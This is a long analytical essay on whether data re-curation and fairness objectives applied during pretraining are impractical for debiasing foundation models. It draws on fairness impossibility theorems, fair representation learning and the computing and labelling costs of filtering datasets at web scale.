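# Why pre-processing and one-step debiasing are considered impractical for foundation models

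## The argument and the methods it compares

Debiasing means changing a machine-learning model, its training data or its inputs so that the model stops favouring or harming people because of characteristics such as gender or race. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many different applications are built, can alter the data before training, add a fairness goal to the training itself, or adjust the finished model. In 2022, a group of researchers in Brazil surveyed the methods then available and recommended adjusting finished models instead of using either of the first two approaches. They argued that altering the data costs too much and may weaken the model, and that no single fairness goal suits every use of a foundation model. Whether their advice is sound depends on some mathematics, the price of processing very large datasets, and what happens when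 developers ignore it.

### Foundation models and the bias in their data

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, coined the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples included BERT and GPT-3, which work with text, and CLIP, which relates images to text. The first and most expensive training run, called pretraining, uses general material such as web pages or captioned photographs. Nobody has to label this material by hand because the data already contain the correct answers. BERT learns to predict a word missing from a sentence, GPT-3 learns to predict the next word, and CLIP learns to match captions to images. These tasks are rarely useful in themselves, but a network that learns to do them well also learns a great deal about language or images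 that other tasks require.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, on a much smaller dataset and usually for a narrower purpose. For example, a company that wants to sort customer complaints can train BERT on some labelled complaints, which is far cheaper than building a model from scratch. Fine-tuning changes some or all of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Prompting changes only the input text, not the weights, for instance by describing the task in a sentence or two.

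Many applications are built on a few foundation models, and Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted model inherits the flaws of the original. Improvements to the original can also reach everything built on it at once, so fixing bias at the source is attractive if anyone can afford to do it.

Much of the bias comes from the data. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines "social bias" as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power, and a "protected attribute" as the shared trait, such as race or age, that defines a group. Developers have, for example, pretrained open versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used detection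 software to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the collection. About 42% of the gender labels were male and 35% female, with the rest unclear or mixed. Among images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than usual. The share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, the share perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, and the share perceived as White was 22% lower.

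The surplus of men and the crime captions are different problems. The surplus encourages representation bias, a tendency to favour one group when nothing in the input indicates a group, as when a model links random objects with men. The captions encourage association bias, a learned link between a group and something else, such as crime or an occupation. A developer could balance the numbers of men and women without changing these associations.

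Girrbach and colleagues tested how much of the bias in the data ends up in the models. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they measured how often the matching images showed women rather than men. They then measured whether CLIP placed the category's name closer to pictures of women or to pictures of men. A linear fit from data to model accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the test photographs, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. This is good evidence that the data matter, but it is only a correlation, because the team did not retrain a model on altered data to see whether the bias went away. Their results for race were inconclusive because the categories appeared too rarely with people who did not look white.

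### Four families of method

*Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (Parraga, More and colleagues, 2022) reviews 95 debiasing methods for neural networks that process images, text or both. *ACM Computing Surveys* later published the survey as *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Parraga, Móre and colleagues, 2025). Earlier surveys had sorted debiasing methods by whether they act before, during or after training. Parraga and colleagues thought this too coarse now that so much work starts from an existing model, and they proposed four families instead.

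Distributional methods change the dataset before training starts. A developer might discard or repeat instances (single items of training data, such as a document or a captioned image) until men and women appear equally often. Most authors call this pre-processing. Parraga and colleagues use the term only for changes to the training data, but Gallegos and colleagues, in a competing classification, apply it to any change in a model's inputs, including a prompt.

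One-step training puts the fairness goal into the main training run. A common way is to add a term to the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{fair}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on the task, $L_{\text{fair}}$ might measure the gap between how the model scores men and women, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gap relative to the errors. Other one-step methods train a second network to predict the protected attribute from the main network's internal representations, and penalise the main network when the prediction is correct. Parraga and colleagues point out that these adversarial methods need data labelled with the protected attribute, and that new loss terms may need it too. Web data seldom include these labels.

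Two-step training takes a model that already performs its task but is unfair, and trains it again to make it fairer. The simplest version is fine-tuning. In one of the studies surveyed, Gira and colleagues adjusted about 1% of GPT-2's weights on a curated dataset, which made the model fairer while preserving what it had learned in pretraining. Other versions add new layers to a frozen network or use distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate the unfair one with an added penalty for unfairness.

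Inferential methods act while the model is in use, without changing the training data or the weights. Schick and colleagues, for example, preceded the input with a statement that "the following text discriminates against people because of their gender", and used the resulting shift in word probabilities to make discriminatory output less likely. This category includes prompting and methods that edit the vectors a model uses to represent words or images.

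### The case against intervening early

Near the end of the 2022 version, in a section on open challenges, Parraga and colleagues apply all this to foundation models. Their reasoning comes to four steps:

1. Foundation models train on hundreds of millions or even billions of instances, so re-curating the data to remove bias would cost too much.
2. Changing the data may also harm generalisation, meaning how well the model performs on data and tasks outside its training.
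3. One-step debiasing fails, because nobody can optimise for all notions of fairness at once and foundation models serve many different contexts.
4. The most promising directions are therefore fine-tuning and prompting.

The passage is a few sentences long and contains no cost estimate or experiment. The studies it cites for its recommendation are examples of fine-tuning and prompting, which cannot show that the alternatives fail. The objection to changing the data, its "potential impact" on cost and generalisation, is also worded more mildly than the objection to one-step training, which "should also be avoided". None of this is unusual in the outlook section of a survey, but the evidence for each premise has to come from elsewhere.

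The paper earlier gives one reason for the worry about generalisation, which is that neural networks need a lot of data and balancing groups by deleting instances can leave too little to train on. This is a fair objection to deleting instances, but a much weaker one to adding instances or giving existing ones more weight. The paper also argues that perfectly representative data would still carry society's stereotypes, but that is a doubt about whether changing the data is enough, not about its cost.

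Parraga and colleagues illustrate the claim about notions of fairness with a university that has 30 places and 100 applicants, 70 from a privileged group A and 30 from a marginalised group B. Forty of the A applicants and 12 of the B applicants have the required grades. One model admits 21 applicants from A and 9 from B. That is 30% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, the requirement that groups receive an outcome at the same rate. But if everyone admitted is qualified, the model has accepted 53% of the qualified A applicants and 75% of the qualified B applicants. A different model admits 23 from A and 7 from B. It accepts about 58% of the qualified applicants in each group, but it violates demographic parity because it admits 33% of all A applicants and 23% of all B applicants.

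This shows a tension, not an impossibility. A perverse model could come close to satisfying both requirements by admitting 21 qualified A applicants, 6 qualified B applicants and 3 unqualified B applicants, but it would turn away six qualified members of the group it was meant to help. Some other pairs of requirements provably conflict.

Even if no model can satisfy every notion of fairness, that doesn't count against one-step training in particular, because the same limit applies to fine-tuned and prompted models. The objection rests mainly on the many contexts in which a foundation model is used. A developer who fine-tunes a model to screen loan applications knows its use and can pick a notion of fairness that fits, while a developer who pretrains a model has to pick before the uses are known. The objection is therefore weaker when a developer fine-tunes one model for release to the general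 public, because that developer doesn't know the uses either. It also depends on the assumption that a fairness goal in pretraining must take the form of one of these contested notions. A developer with a more modest aim, such as not linking random objects with men, may have less to choose between.

### What "one-step" has to mean

The term "one-step training" can be confusing because Parraga and colleagues define it relative to the final task. A method counts as one-step if no biased model for that task exists yet and a developer produces a fair one in a single round of optimisation, even if the network has already learned from a large general dataset. They explicitly reserve "pre-trained" for networks already trained on the final task.

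A hospital might take a general image model and train it once, with a fairness term in the loss, to recognise skin disease. This is one-step training by the survey's definition, but nearly everyone else would call it fine-tuning a foundation model.

Under that definition, the argument contradicts itself. The hospital would have to avoid one-step training and prefer fine-tuning, which are the same thing in this case. The stated reason would not apply either, since the hospital has one task and one context. The argument makes sense only if "one-step" debiasing of a foundation model means applying the fairness goal during pretraining, before anyone adapts the general model. The survey's classification of the literature fits this reading. The work on GPT-2 counts as two-step because GPT-2 had already learned its task, predicting text, in pretraining. To debias GPT-2 in one step, a developer would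 have had to intervene during pretraining.

### Drawbacks of working on finished models

Parraga and colleagues acknowledge problems with their preferred methods. Fine-tuning may not debias the model if no sufficiently large and varied dataset exists. The developer must also know which bias to look for, which can take a lot of testing. Fine-tuning a large model also requires expensive hardware. Loading OPT, an open language model comparable to GPT-3, takes more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory, so they judged fine-tuning it impractical for most purposes. Prompting avoids that expense, but the added words become part of the context and can steer the generated text towards topics the user never raised.

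Recent papers still cite hardware demands as an obstacle. *FairLLaVA* (2026) describes fine-tuning costs as prohibitive for large models that handle images and text, and offers a cheaper variant that leaves the base model mostly unchanged. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids training the base model altogether. It argues that training from human feedback occupies several processors for days, even for a model with seven billion weights, and that companies selling access to their models often withhold the weights.

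Papers from 2026 still give the cost of pretraining as the reason for working on finished models. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for preferring to debias models after training, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) calls retraining language models "prohibitively expensive". A summary of a method by Berg and colleagues, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, likewise notes that few practitioners have the data and resources to recreate such models from scratch. The survey cites this method among its promising directions.

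All this is surely true of the people concerned, but the survey's argument is about a different cost. A university group that wants to test a change to the pretraining data must pay for an entire pretraining run, while a company that is going to pretrain a model anyway pays only for the extra work on the data. The price of the run is a poor guide to the price of that work.

Not everyone who cites the cost believes that late repair works well. Trhlik and colleagues think it often only masks the biases that simple tests can detect. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tried several methods for frozen image models on a benchmark with two misleading cues at once. An ordinary classifier with no debiasing reached 38.7% accuracy on its worst group, while three debiasing methods that rely on a language model to name the cues reached between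 3% and 11%. The cues were backgrounds and nearby objects, so the result bears on social bias only by analogy. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured social bias in more than 780 checkpoints saved during language model training. They found that it appears early in pretraining and mostly persists, and they conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining.

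## What theory says about a single fairness objective

Parraga and colleagues object to one-step training because nobody can optimise for every notion of fairness at once, and because foundation models serve many contexts. Notions of fairness can conflict even within a single task that the developer fully understands, such as admitting students. With a foundation model, the developer also doesn't know what the tasks will be. Theorists have proved results about both problems, but these results rule out only a guarantee of fairness, and developers can make a model fairer without one.

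### Three notions in symbols

Suppose a model decides which applicants to accept. Let $Y=1$ if an applicant is really qualified and $Y=0$ if not, let $\hat{Y}=1$ if the model accepts the applicant, and let $G$ be the applicant's group, either $a$ or $b$. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

Equalized odds requires equal acceptance rates among the qualified and, separately, among the unqualified:

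$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

With $y=0$, each side is a false positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified applicants whom the model wrongly accepts. With $y=1$, each side is one minus the false negative rate (FNR), the share of qualified applicants whom the model wrongly rejects. Equal precision turns the condition around and requires that an acceptance mean the same thing in both groups:

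$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=b)$$

Precision is also known as positive predictive value (PPV), and equal precision as predictive parity.

Demographic parity is the only one of these that a developer can check without knowing who is qualified. That helps when past discrimination has distorted the records, but it also means, as Parraga and colleagues point out, that a model could pick men at random and women on merit and still pass.

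In their admissions example, 40 of 70 applicants from group A and 12 of 30 from group B are qualified. The table below shows this example under all three definitions, with the figure for A before the figure for B in each cell.

| Who gets in | Acceptance rate | Rate among qualified | Rate among unqualified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 A and 9 B, all qualified | 30%, 30% | 53%, 75% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
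| 23 A and 7 B, all qualified | 33%, 23% | 58%, 58% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| 21 A and 9 B, including 3 unqualified B | 30%, 30% | 53%, 50% | 0%, 17% | 100%, 67% |

The first two models each equalise one rate at the expense of the other. The perverse model in the last row nearly equalises both, but it has large gaps in precision and in the false positive rate.

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for a simple reason. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. The group's acceptance rate is then $p(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. If both groups have the same error rates, their acceptance rates differ by

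$$(p_a - p_b)(1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR})$$

If a model has the same false positive and false negative rates in two groups, it accepts both groups at the same rate only if their base rates are equal or if it accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, as a lottery would. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.25 and both error rates at 0.2, the model accepts 50% of the first group and 35% of the second.

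### Equal precision against equal error rates

The best-known conflict is between equal precision and equalized odds, and it emerged from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable White defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that its scores had equal precision for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that they could both be right, and that equal precision led to the disparity ProPublica found.

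The argument needs only some counting. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ are positive, meaning that they have the property the model is looking for. The model correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. If a share PPV of everyone flagged is truly positive, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives for each true one. Dividing the number of false positives by the $(1-p)N$ people who are truly negative gives

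$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If a model has a precision (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in two groups with different shares of positives, its false positive rates must differ. In a group of 1,000 that is half positive, the model flags 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly, and those 100 are 20% of the 500 negatives. In a group of 1,000 that is a quarter positive, it flags 200 correctly and 50 wrongly, and those 50 are only 6.7% of the 750 negatives. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 20% while keeping the same FNR would produce 150 false positives in that group and lower its precision from 80% to 57%.

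In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With those base rates in the formula, if precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

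When a model accepts nobody unqualified, its precision (PPV) is 1 and the formula gives a false positive rate of zero whatever the base rate. Chouldechova accordingly stated the formula for a precision strictly between 0 and 1 in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), the first version of the paper. In the admissions example, the model that admits 23 and 7 applicants admits nobody unqualified, which is why it can have equal precision and almost exactly equal error rates for the two groups, although their base rates are 57% and 40%. The survey's example therefore illustrates the conflict with demographic parity but not the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates, which appears only when a model accepts some unqualified people.

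Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for models that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They required calibration within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are actually positive. They also required that positive people receive the same average score in both groups, and that negative people do too. A model can meet all three requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

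The proof is short. Calibration makes the total of the scores in a group equal to the number of positive people in it. Let $x$ be the average score of negative people and $y$ the average score of positive people, the same in both groups. Then each group must satisfy

$$(1-p)x + py = p, \quad \text{or} \quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

If the base rates differ, $x$ has to equal two different multiples of $1-y$. The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. Calibration also covers people with low scores, so it rules out the admissions model that the other formula allowed. Among the applicants whom that model rejects, 36% of those from group A are qualified, compared with 22% of those from group B.

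The proof holds however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it applies to human judges as well as to algorithms. It also applies to a model whether a developer pretrained it with a fairness term, fine-tuned it afterwards or only prompted it.

### How much a small tolerance helps

These theorems are about exact equality, which hardly anyone demands in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting the conditions requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But "nearly" can include a wide range of gaps. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that if a developer tolerates a small gap on each measure, large sets of models have similar precision, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups, even when the groups' base rates differ moderately. Experiments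 on five real datasets supported this finding.

Suppose a model has a precision (PPV) of 80% and false negative and false positive rates of 20% in a group where half the people are qualified. In a second group of 1,000 people, 400 are qualified, and the model accepts 328 of them along with 96 of the 600 unqualified people. Its false negative rate there is 18%, its false positive rate 16% and its precision 77%. Every gap between the groups is under five percentage points, although their base rates differ by ten points. If the second group's base rate were 25%, the model could not keep all three gaps within five points. Even with both error rates at 15%, the lowest a five-point gap permits, its precision would be only about 65%.

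Bell and colleagues also found that scarcity can help, because when a university has few places, few unqualified people can get one, and the false positive rate stays low in every group. Whether a conflict matters therefore depends on the base rates, the tolerance and the number of places. A developer who knows the task can work this out in advance, but one pretraining a foundation model usually can't.

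### Tasks that nobody has chosen yet

The survey's point about many contexts therefore needs a different kind of theorem. A neural network turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers that a later classifier can use to make its decision. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved that trying to train a representation that makes every classifier built on it fair, whatever the task, is "basically a futile effort".

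The result for demographic parity has a short proof. If a classifier accepts some people and rejects others, there must be an accepted person in one group and a rejected person in the other, since otherwise it would treat everyone alike. In a population where half the people are like that accepted person and half are like that rejected person, the classifier accepts 100% of one group and 0% of the other. So every classifier that is not constant violates demographic parity on some population, and any representation that carries information permits such a classifier.

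That population is contrived, but milder versions are common. Lechner and colleagues give the example of two jobs that require similar skills but attract different applicants. A classifier might accept men and women at the same rate for one job but not the other, simply because different men and women applied. The proof shows that no design can keep the gap small on every population, but not how large the gap will be on a realistic one. Because the proof applies to every classifier, a bank that fine-tunes a model until it satisfies demographic parity among this year's applicants has no guarantee that the model will satisfy it among next year's applicants.

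A guarantee of demographic parity is possible if the population stays fixed. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a method that lets the user choose a maximum gap and a confidence level. With that confidence, no later classifier will exceed the gap, even one designed to discriminate. This does not contradict Lechner and colleagues as long as the guarantee covers only the population that the developer sampled.

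Equalized odds is harder because it depends on who is qualified, which changes with the task. Lechner and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that no representation can allow perfect accuracy on two tasks while ensuring that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds on both. The theorem applies when the tasks share a population, the groups have different base rates for at least one task, and the tasks are neither identical nor the same with the labels swapped.

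Suppose that one task is to predict who will repay a loan and the other is to predict who needs medical treatment. A representation that allows perfect accuracy on both also lets a lender grant loans according to medical need. To rule out discrimination by such a lender, each classifier would have to satisfy equalized odds when used to predict the other task's outcome. Lechner and colleagues show algebraically that this is possible only if the groups have equal base rates on both tasks.

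No honest lender would do this. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it depends heavily on the possibility of a malicious user. It uses a standard that Lechner and colleagues call adversarial fairness, which requires every possible classifier built on the representation to be fair, including malicious and absurd ones. They also define a less strict standard that covers only the most accurate classifiers. The representation in the loan example meets that standard on both tasks, since a classifier that makes no errors has equal error rates. Real classifiers do make errors, so this doesn't prove they will be fair.

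A developer who releases a foundation model's weights could not stop such a user anyway. Lechner and colleagues assume that users see only the representation, but someone who fine-tunes an open model has the original text or images and can also change the representation.

In the same paper, Lechner and colleagues prove a result that supports the survey's case better than the main theorem does. Extra information never removes a fair and accurate option for a user who is trying to be fair. If the user is malicious, it can only increase the scope for discrimination. In one of their examples, two features are each harmless alone but together reveal everyone's group and permit the greatest possible unfairness. A developer who removes information about gender during pretraining therefore protects people from careless or hostile users, but may also deprive conscientious users of information they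 need to correct a bias.

### An approximate guarantee and its price

*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) studies what remains possible if the population does not shift and approximate fairness is enough. Its guarantee depends on how well the best possible classifiers could use the representation to predict a person's group, which should be as poorly as possible, and the target of the later task, which should be as well as possible.

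They measure both with a distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A representation is $\alpha$-fair if the distributions for the two groups are at most $\alpha$ apart. It is $\beta$-discriminative for a task if the distributions for positive and negative people are at least $1-\beta$ apart. Shen and colleagues prove that each of seven measures of unfairness, including the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds, is then at most

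$$C \cdot \max(\alpha, \beta)$$

where $C$ depends on the measure, the base rates and the sizes of the groups.

For demographic parity, $\alpha$ alone bounds the gap, because a classifier's acceptance rates cannot differ between groups by more than the distributions of their representations do. Equalized odds also requires $\beta$, because a representation can hide gender in the population as a whole and still reveal it among the qualified, and a classifier could use that information. If the representation also separates the qualified from the unqualified almost perfectly, this can happen only to a small extent.

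If a representation reveals nothing about group membership, any classifier built on it accepts both groups at the same rate. When base rates differ, such a classifier must make some wrong decisions. For example, if half of one group is qualified and a quarter of the other, no single acceptance rate can be correct for both. Shen and colleagues accordingly prove that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cannot both be zero unless the base rates are equal.

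Their experiments trained representations before choosing any task, by adding a fairness penalty to a general training loss. This is a small-scale version of the practice that Parraga and colleagues advise against. On US census records, the network learned to reconstruct its input while hiding gender. A strong classifier's accuracy at guessing gender fell from 85% to 57%, where 50% is chance, and the demographic parity gap in later predictions of income fell from 17.7 percentage points to 2.9. But accuracy at predicting income also fell, from 81% to 68%. (All these accuracies are averages over the two classes.)

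The loss of accuracy almost disappeared with photographs of objects on a robot arm, where the protected attribute was colour and was unrelated to the targets. The network hid colour nearly completely, and later classifiers predicted the objects' shape and size slightly better than before. The loss was large again with faces. After training on about three million photographs, the network that hid gender found another picture of the same person on the first attempt 34% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary network. The best gender classifier was still right 76% of the time.

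The formal guarantees were looser than the measured results. On the census data, the guaranteed limit on the demographic parity gap was 14.6 points, five times the measured gap. The measured gap in acceptance rates among qualified people fell from 9.6 points to 3.8, but the guaranteed limit was 100 points, the largest gap possible.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no useful guarantee for a task on which the representation is uninformative, but argue that nobody is likely to deploy such an inaccurate classifier. This seems optimistic, since institutions do make decisions with mediocre predictions. The value of $\beta$ also depends on the target, so a developer can prove in advance that some limit will exist, but nobody can calculate it until the task is known.

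### From classifiers to general-purpose language models

These theorems are about yes-or-no decisions, which most uses of a large language model (LLM) don't involve. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that generality makes the problem worse, and that even a single serious fairness requirement is intractable for a general-purpose model, let alone several at once.

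A developer can compare a hiring tool's error rates across its applicants. Anthis and colleagues argue in part that a model trained on web text has no obvious population on which to require equal error rates, because the text is not a database of people. Even if there were one, they add, citing Lechner and colleagues, fairness on that population would not carry over to others.

They also argue that the attributes a model should ignore depend on how it is used. A lender may want gender left out of its decisions. But someone who asks for help with an email about a conflict at work may need the model to understand the gender dynamics, and a doctor may need it to consider sex or pregnancy. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in some context would leave the model with little information to use in any context. Deleting attributes from text doesn't work either, because language models can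 infer an author's age, gender and location from other clues.

This supports Parraga and colleagues' doubts about a single fairness goal in pretraining, but not their remedy. Anthis and colleagues say that making a model fair for every task would require changing how it relates its variables only when someone uses it for a particular task, which they call infeasible with current methods such as supervised fine-tuning. They add that fairness does not compose, so a system built from two fair models can be unfair. A company that fine-tunes a fair chatbot and connects it to a fair image generator would still have to test the combination.

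The argument is persuasive that fairness cannot be guaranteed, but less persuasive that it is impossible. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically or measure how far real systems can partly satisfy existing definitions of fairness, and that new definitions might avoid the difficulties. Bell and colleagues found many models that approximately meet conflicting requirements when base rates are not too far apart, so Anthis and colleagues' claim that such requirements cannot be met in real-world environments "even to an approximation" is too strong as a general statement.

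Their recommendations are more moderate. They want developers to test fairness in specific contexts, using information about how people use the models. They also suggest that a capable model might eventually follow a general instruction to apply whatever notion of fairness suits the situation.

### Choosing the notion early or late

The theorems apply regardless of when debiasing happens, so a single fine-tuning run or a fixed prompt involves the same compromise as a fairness term in pretraining. Late methods have an advantage only when different users adapt the model differently, as when a university equalises admission rates and a lender equalises error rates. This advantage is the best part of the survey's argument, but it depends on the university and the lender each doing their own debiasing.

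The theorems also apply to a model trained without a fairness term, because it still has some pattern of errors. So even though no objective is fair in every sense, it doesn't follow that one-step training should be avoided. The sensible comparison is between two imperfect models. In the census experiment by Shen and colleagues, one model had a sixth of the other's demographic parity gap but was 13 points less accurate at predicting income, and someone could reasonably prefer either.

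The conflict between error rates and precision does not arise when a language model is pretrained, because the model predicts words, and words can't be classed as qualified or unqualified. A developer could require the model to give "he" and "she" equal probability after a sentence with no clue to gender, and Chouldechova's formula would not rule this out. Some people would instead want the probabilities to match the real workforce when the sentence mentions a nurse or a chief executive, but their disagreement about the target would not prove that every target is unattainable.

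The more serious worry is that an early objective removes information that later users need, as Lechner and colleagues' result about conscientious users implies and the face experiment illustrates. Even this worry applies only if the developer has to choose the protected attribute during pretraining. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) presents a pretrained model for tables of data that avoids this choice by letting users name the attribute themselves. Such models take some labelled rows as examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. A bank predicting income marks the gender column in its example rows, but doesn't need to know the gender of new clients. The model is designed to ignore gender and anything that stands in for it.

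The model learned to do this from artificial tables. For each table, the training procedure picked a random column as the protected attribute. As in other adversarial training, the network learned an internal representation that helped predict the label but made the protected attribute hard to predict. Because the protected attribute changed from table to table, the network had to learn to disregard whichever attribute the examples marked as protected, rather than permanently erase one kind of information.

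Kenfack and colleagues tested the model on 120 tasks from US census surveys and 12 from other sources. The census tasks covered five prediction problems and eight states, with gender, age or race as the protected attribute. Measured unfairness was 32% to 75% lower than for the strongest ordinary model of this kind, and accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. Gaps in both demographic parity and equalized odds shrank. This result is a counterexample to the claim that a fairness goal in pretraining must commit every user to the same protected attribute. It doesn't conflict with any of the theorems, because it isn't a universal guarantee.

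Kenfack and colleagues still had to pretrain a separate version for each weight on the fairness term, so a bank cannot adjust the balance between fairness and accuracy within one model. Pretraining also fixes the general notion of fairness. An earlier model, FairPFN, was pretrained for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's outcome would have been the same in another group. In Kenfack and colleagues' tests, it achieved only part of the benefit on measures of group fairness. The method is unusually easy to apply to tables, because a user can point to the gender column. Web text and captioned images have no such column, so a developer who wanted to copy the method would first have to find a way to mark the attribute.

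## What re-curation costs at the scale of billions

Rebalancing web text or captioned images involves several expenses, which Parraga and colleagues treat as one. The developer first has to label instances by content and by the groups that appear in them, then compute which instances to keep or how heavily to weight them, and accept or replace the data lost along the way. If the model already exists, the developer also has to retrain it. The cheapest of these steps can cost a few thousand dollars, and the most expensive can cost hundreds of millions.

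### Labelling by hand

LAION-400M illustrates the scale of re-curation. Girrbach and colleagues used software to draw boxes around 277 million people in this image collection, then labelled the 200 million whose boxes were at least 30 pixels on the shorter side.

Suppose a company hires workers to do the same labelling at one cent per judgement, and three workers judge each person's gender and race so that a majority can settle disagreements. The 1.2 billion judgements would cost $12 million. At five seconds each, they would take about 1.7 million hours, a year's full-time work for more than 800 people. The one-cent price is an assumption and probably too low, since it comes to $7.20 an hour. At that price, labelling ten billion images with as many people per image would cost $300 million. Judging whether a web page stereotypes anyone would take longer than five seconds, because workers would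 have to read the page first.

To re-curate a dataset, a developer needs only enough human labels to train a classifier, which can label the rest. Labelling half a million people in the same way would cost $30,000. Parraga and colleagues would be right about the cost if everything had to be labelled by hand.

### What a classifier gets wrong

Using a classifier introduces labelling errors, but for large groups these matter less than one might expect. For example, in a dataset of 600 men and 400 women, a classifier might be right about 95% of the men and 85% of the women. It would label 370 people as women, 340 of them correctly, and 630 as men, including 60 women. If the developer then discards people labelled as men at random until 370 remain, the dataset will have about 365 men and 375 women, which is nearly balanced even though the classifier mislabelled 90 people.

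When a group is small, most of the people a classifier assigns to it can be labelled wrongly. Suppose that 2% of a million people belong to some ethnic group, and that a classifier recognises 90% of them but also wrongly includes 5% of everyone else. It labels 18,000 people correctly and 49,000 wrongly, so almost three quarters of the people with the label don't belong to the group. A developer who gave the labelled people half of the total weight would think the group now made up 50% of the data, when its real share would be about 13.5%. Chouldechova's formula applies here again, because a low base rate lowers precision.

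Labeling errors that follow a stereotype distort the measurement of bias. If a classifier tends to mistake women in hard hats for men, the labels will show more men on building sites than the photographs do, and a developer trying to remove the link between men and construction would overestimate how strong it is. The classifier also infers gender from appearance, which may not match how a person identifies.

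A file of guesses about the race of millions of people is sensitive. Girrbach and colleagues release their gender and race labels, and the classifiers that produced them, only to people who apply and accept the terms of use.

Even in medicine, where hospitals keep records of their patients, public datasets often lack demographic information. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 large public datasets of medical images, half of which report no demographic information. Ten report sex. Four report race, and those four contain only about 2% of the images listed. Queiroz and colleagues attribute such gaps in general to legal, ethical and practical constraints.

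They also discuss a workaround in which an existing foundation model clusters similar images and the developer balances the clusters. In one study they cite, this turned a 4.44% gender imbalance into an even split without gender labels. They warn that such methods can be inaccurate and systematically biased, and they want dataset owners to collect protected attributes for at least a test set. That seems sensible, because without some real labels a developer can't tell whether the clusters correspond to groups of people or to brands of scanner.

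### The computing bill for a filter

The cost of running a classifier depends mainly on its size. For each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, every weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A classifier with $n$ weights therefore needs about $2nD$ operations to read $D$ tokens. Training a model with $N$ weights on those tokens takes about $6ND$, because the training procedure must also work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, and this costs about twice as much as the forward calculation. If the developer starts from a pool of text $k$ times the size of the final training set, filtering adds the following share to the cost of training:

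$$\frac{2n \cdot kD}{6ND} = \frac{kn}{3N}$$

Running a classifier with 100 million weights over the training set adds 0.33% to the compute needed to train a model with 10 billion weights. If the classifier reads a pool five times as large as the training set, it adds 1.7%.

A dataset ten times the size costs ten times as much to filter, but also ten times as much to train on. If the developer also enlarges the model, as usually happens, filtering takes a smaller share of the total cost. The hundreds of millions of instances that Parraga and colleagues mention therefore make filtering more expensive, but they are not a reason to think that whoever is paying for the training is less able to afford it.

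The size of the classifier matters more. If recognising subtle stereotypes required a language model with 8 billion weights to read every page, filtering would add 27% to the compute needed to train the 10-billion-weight model. Developers usually avoid this by having a large model label a sample of pages and training a small classifier on those labels.

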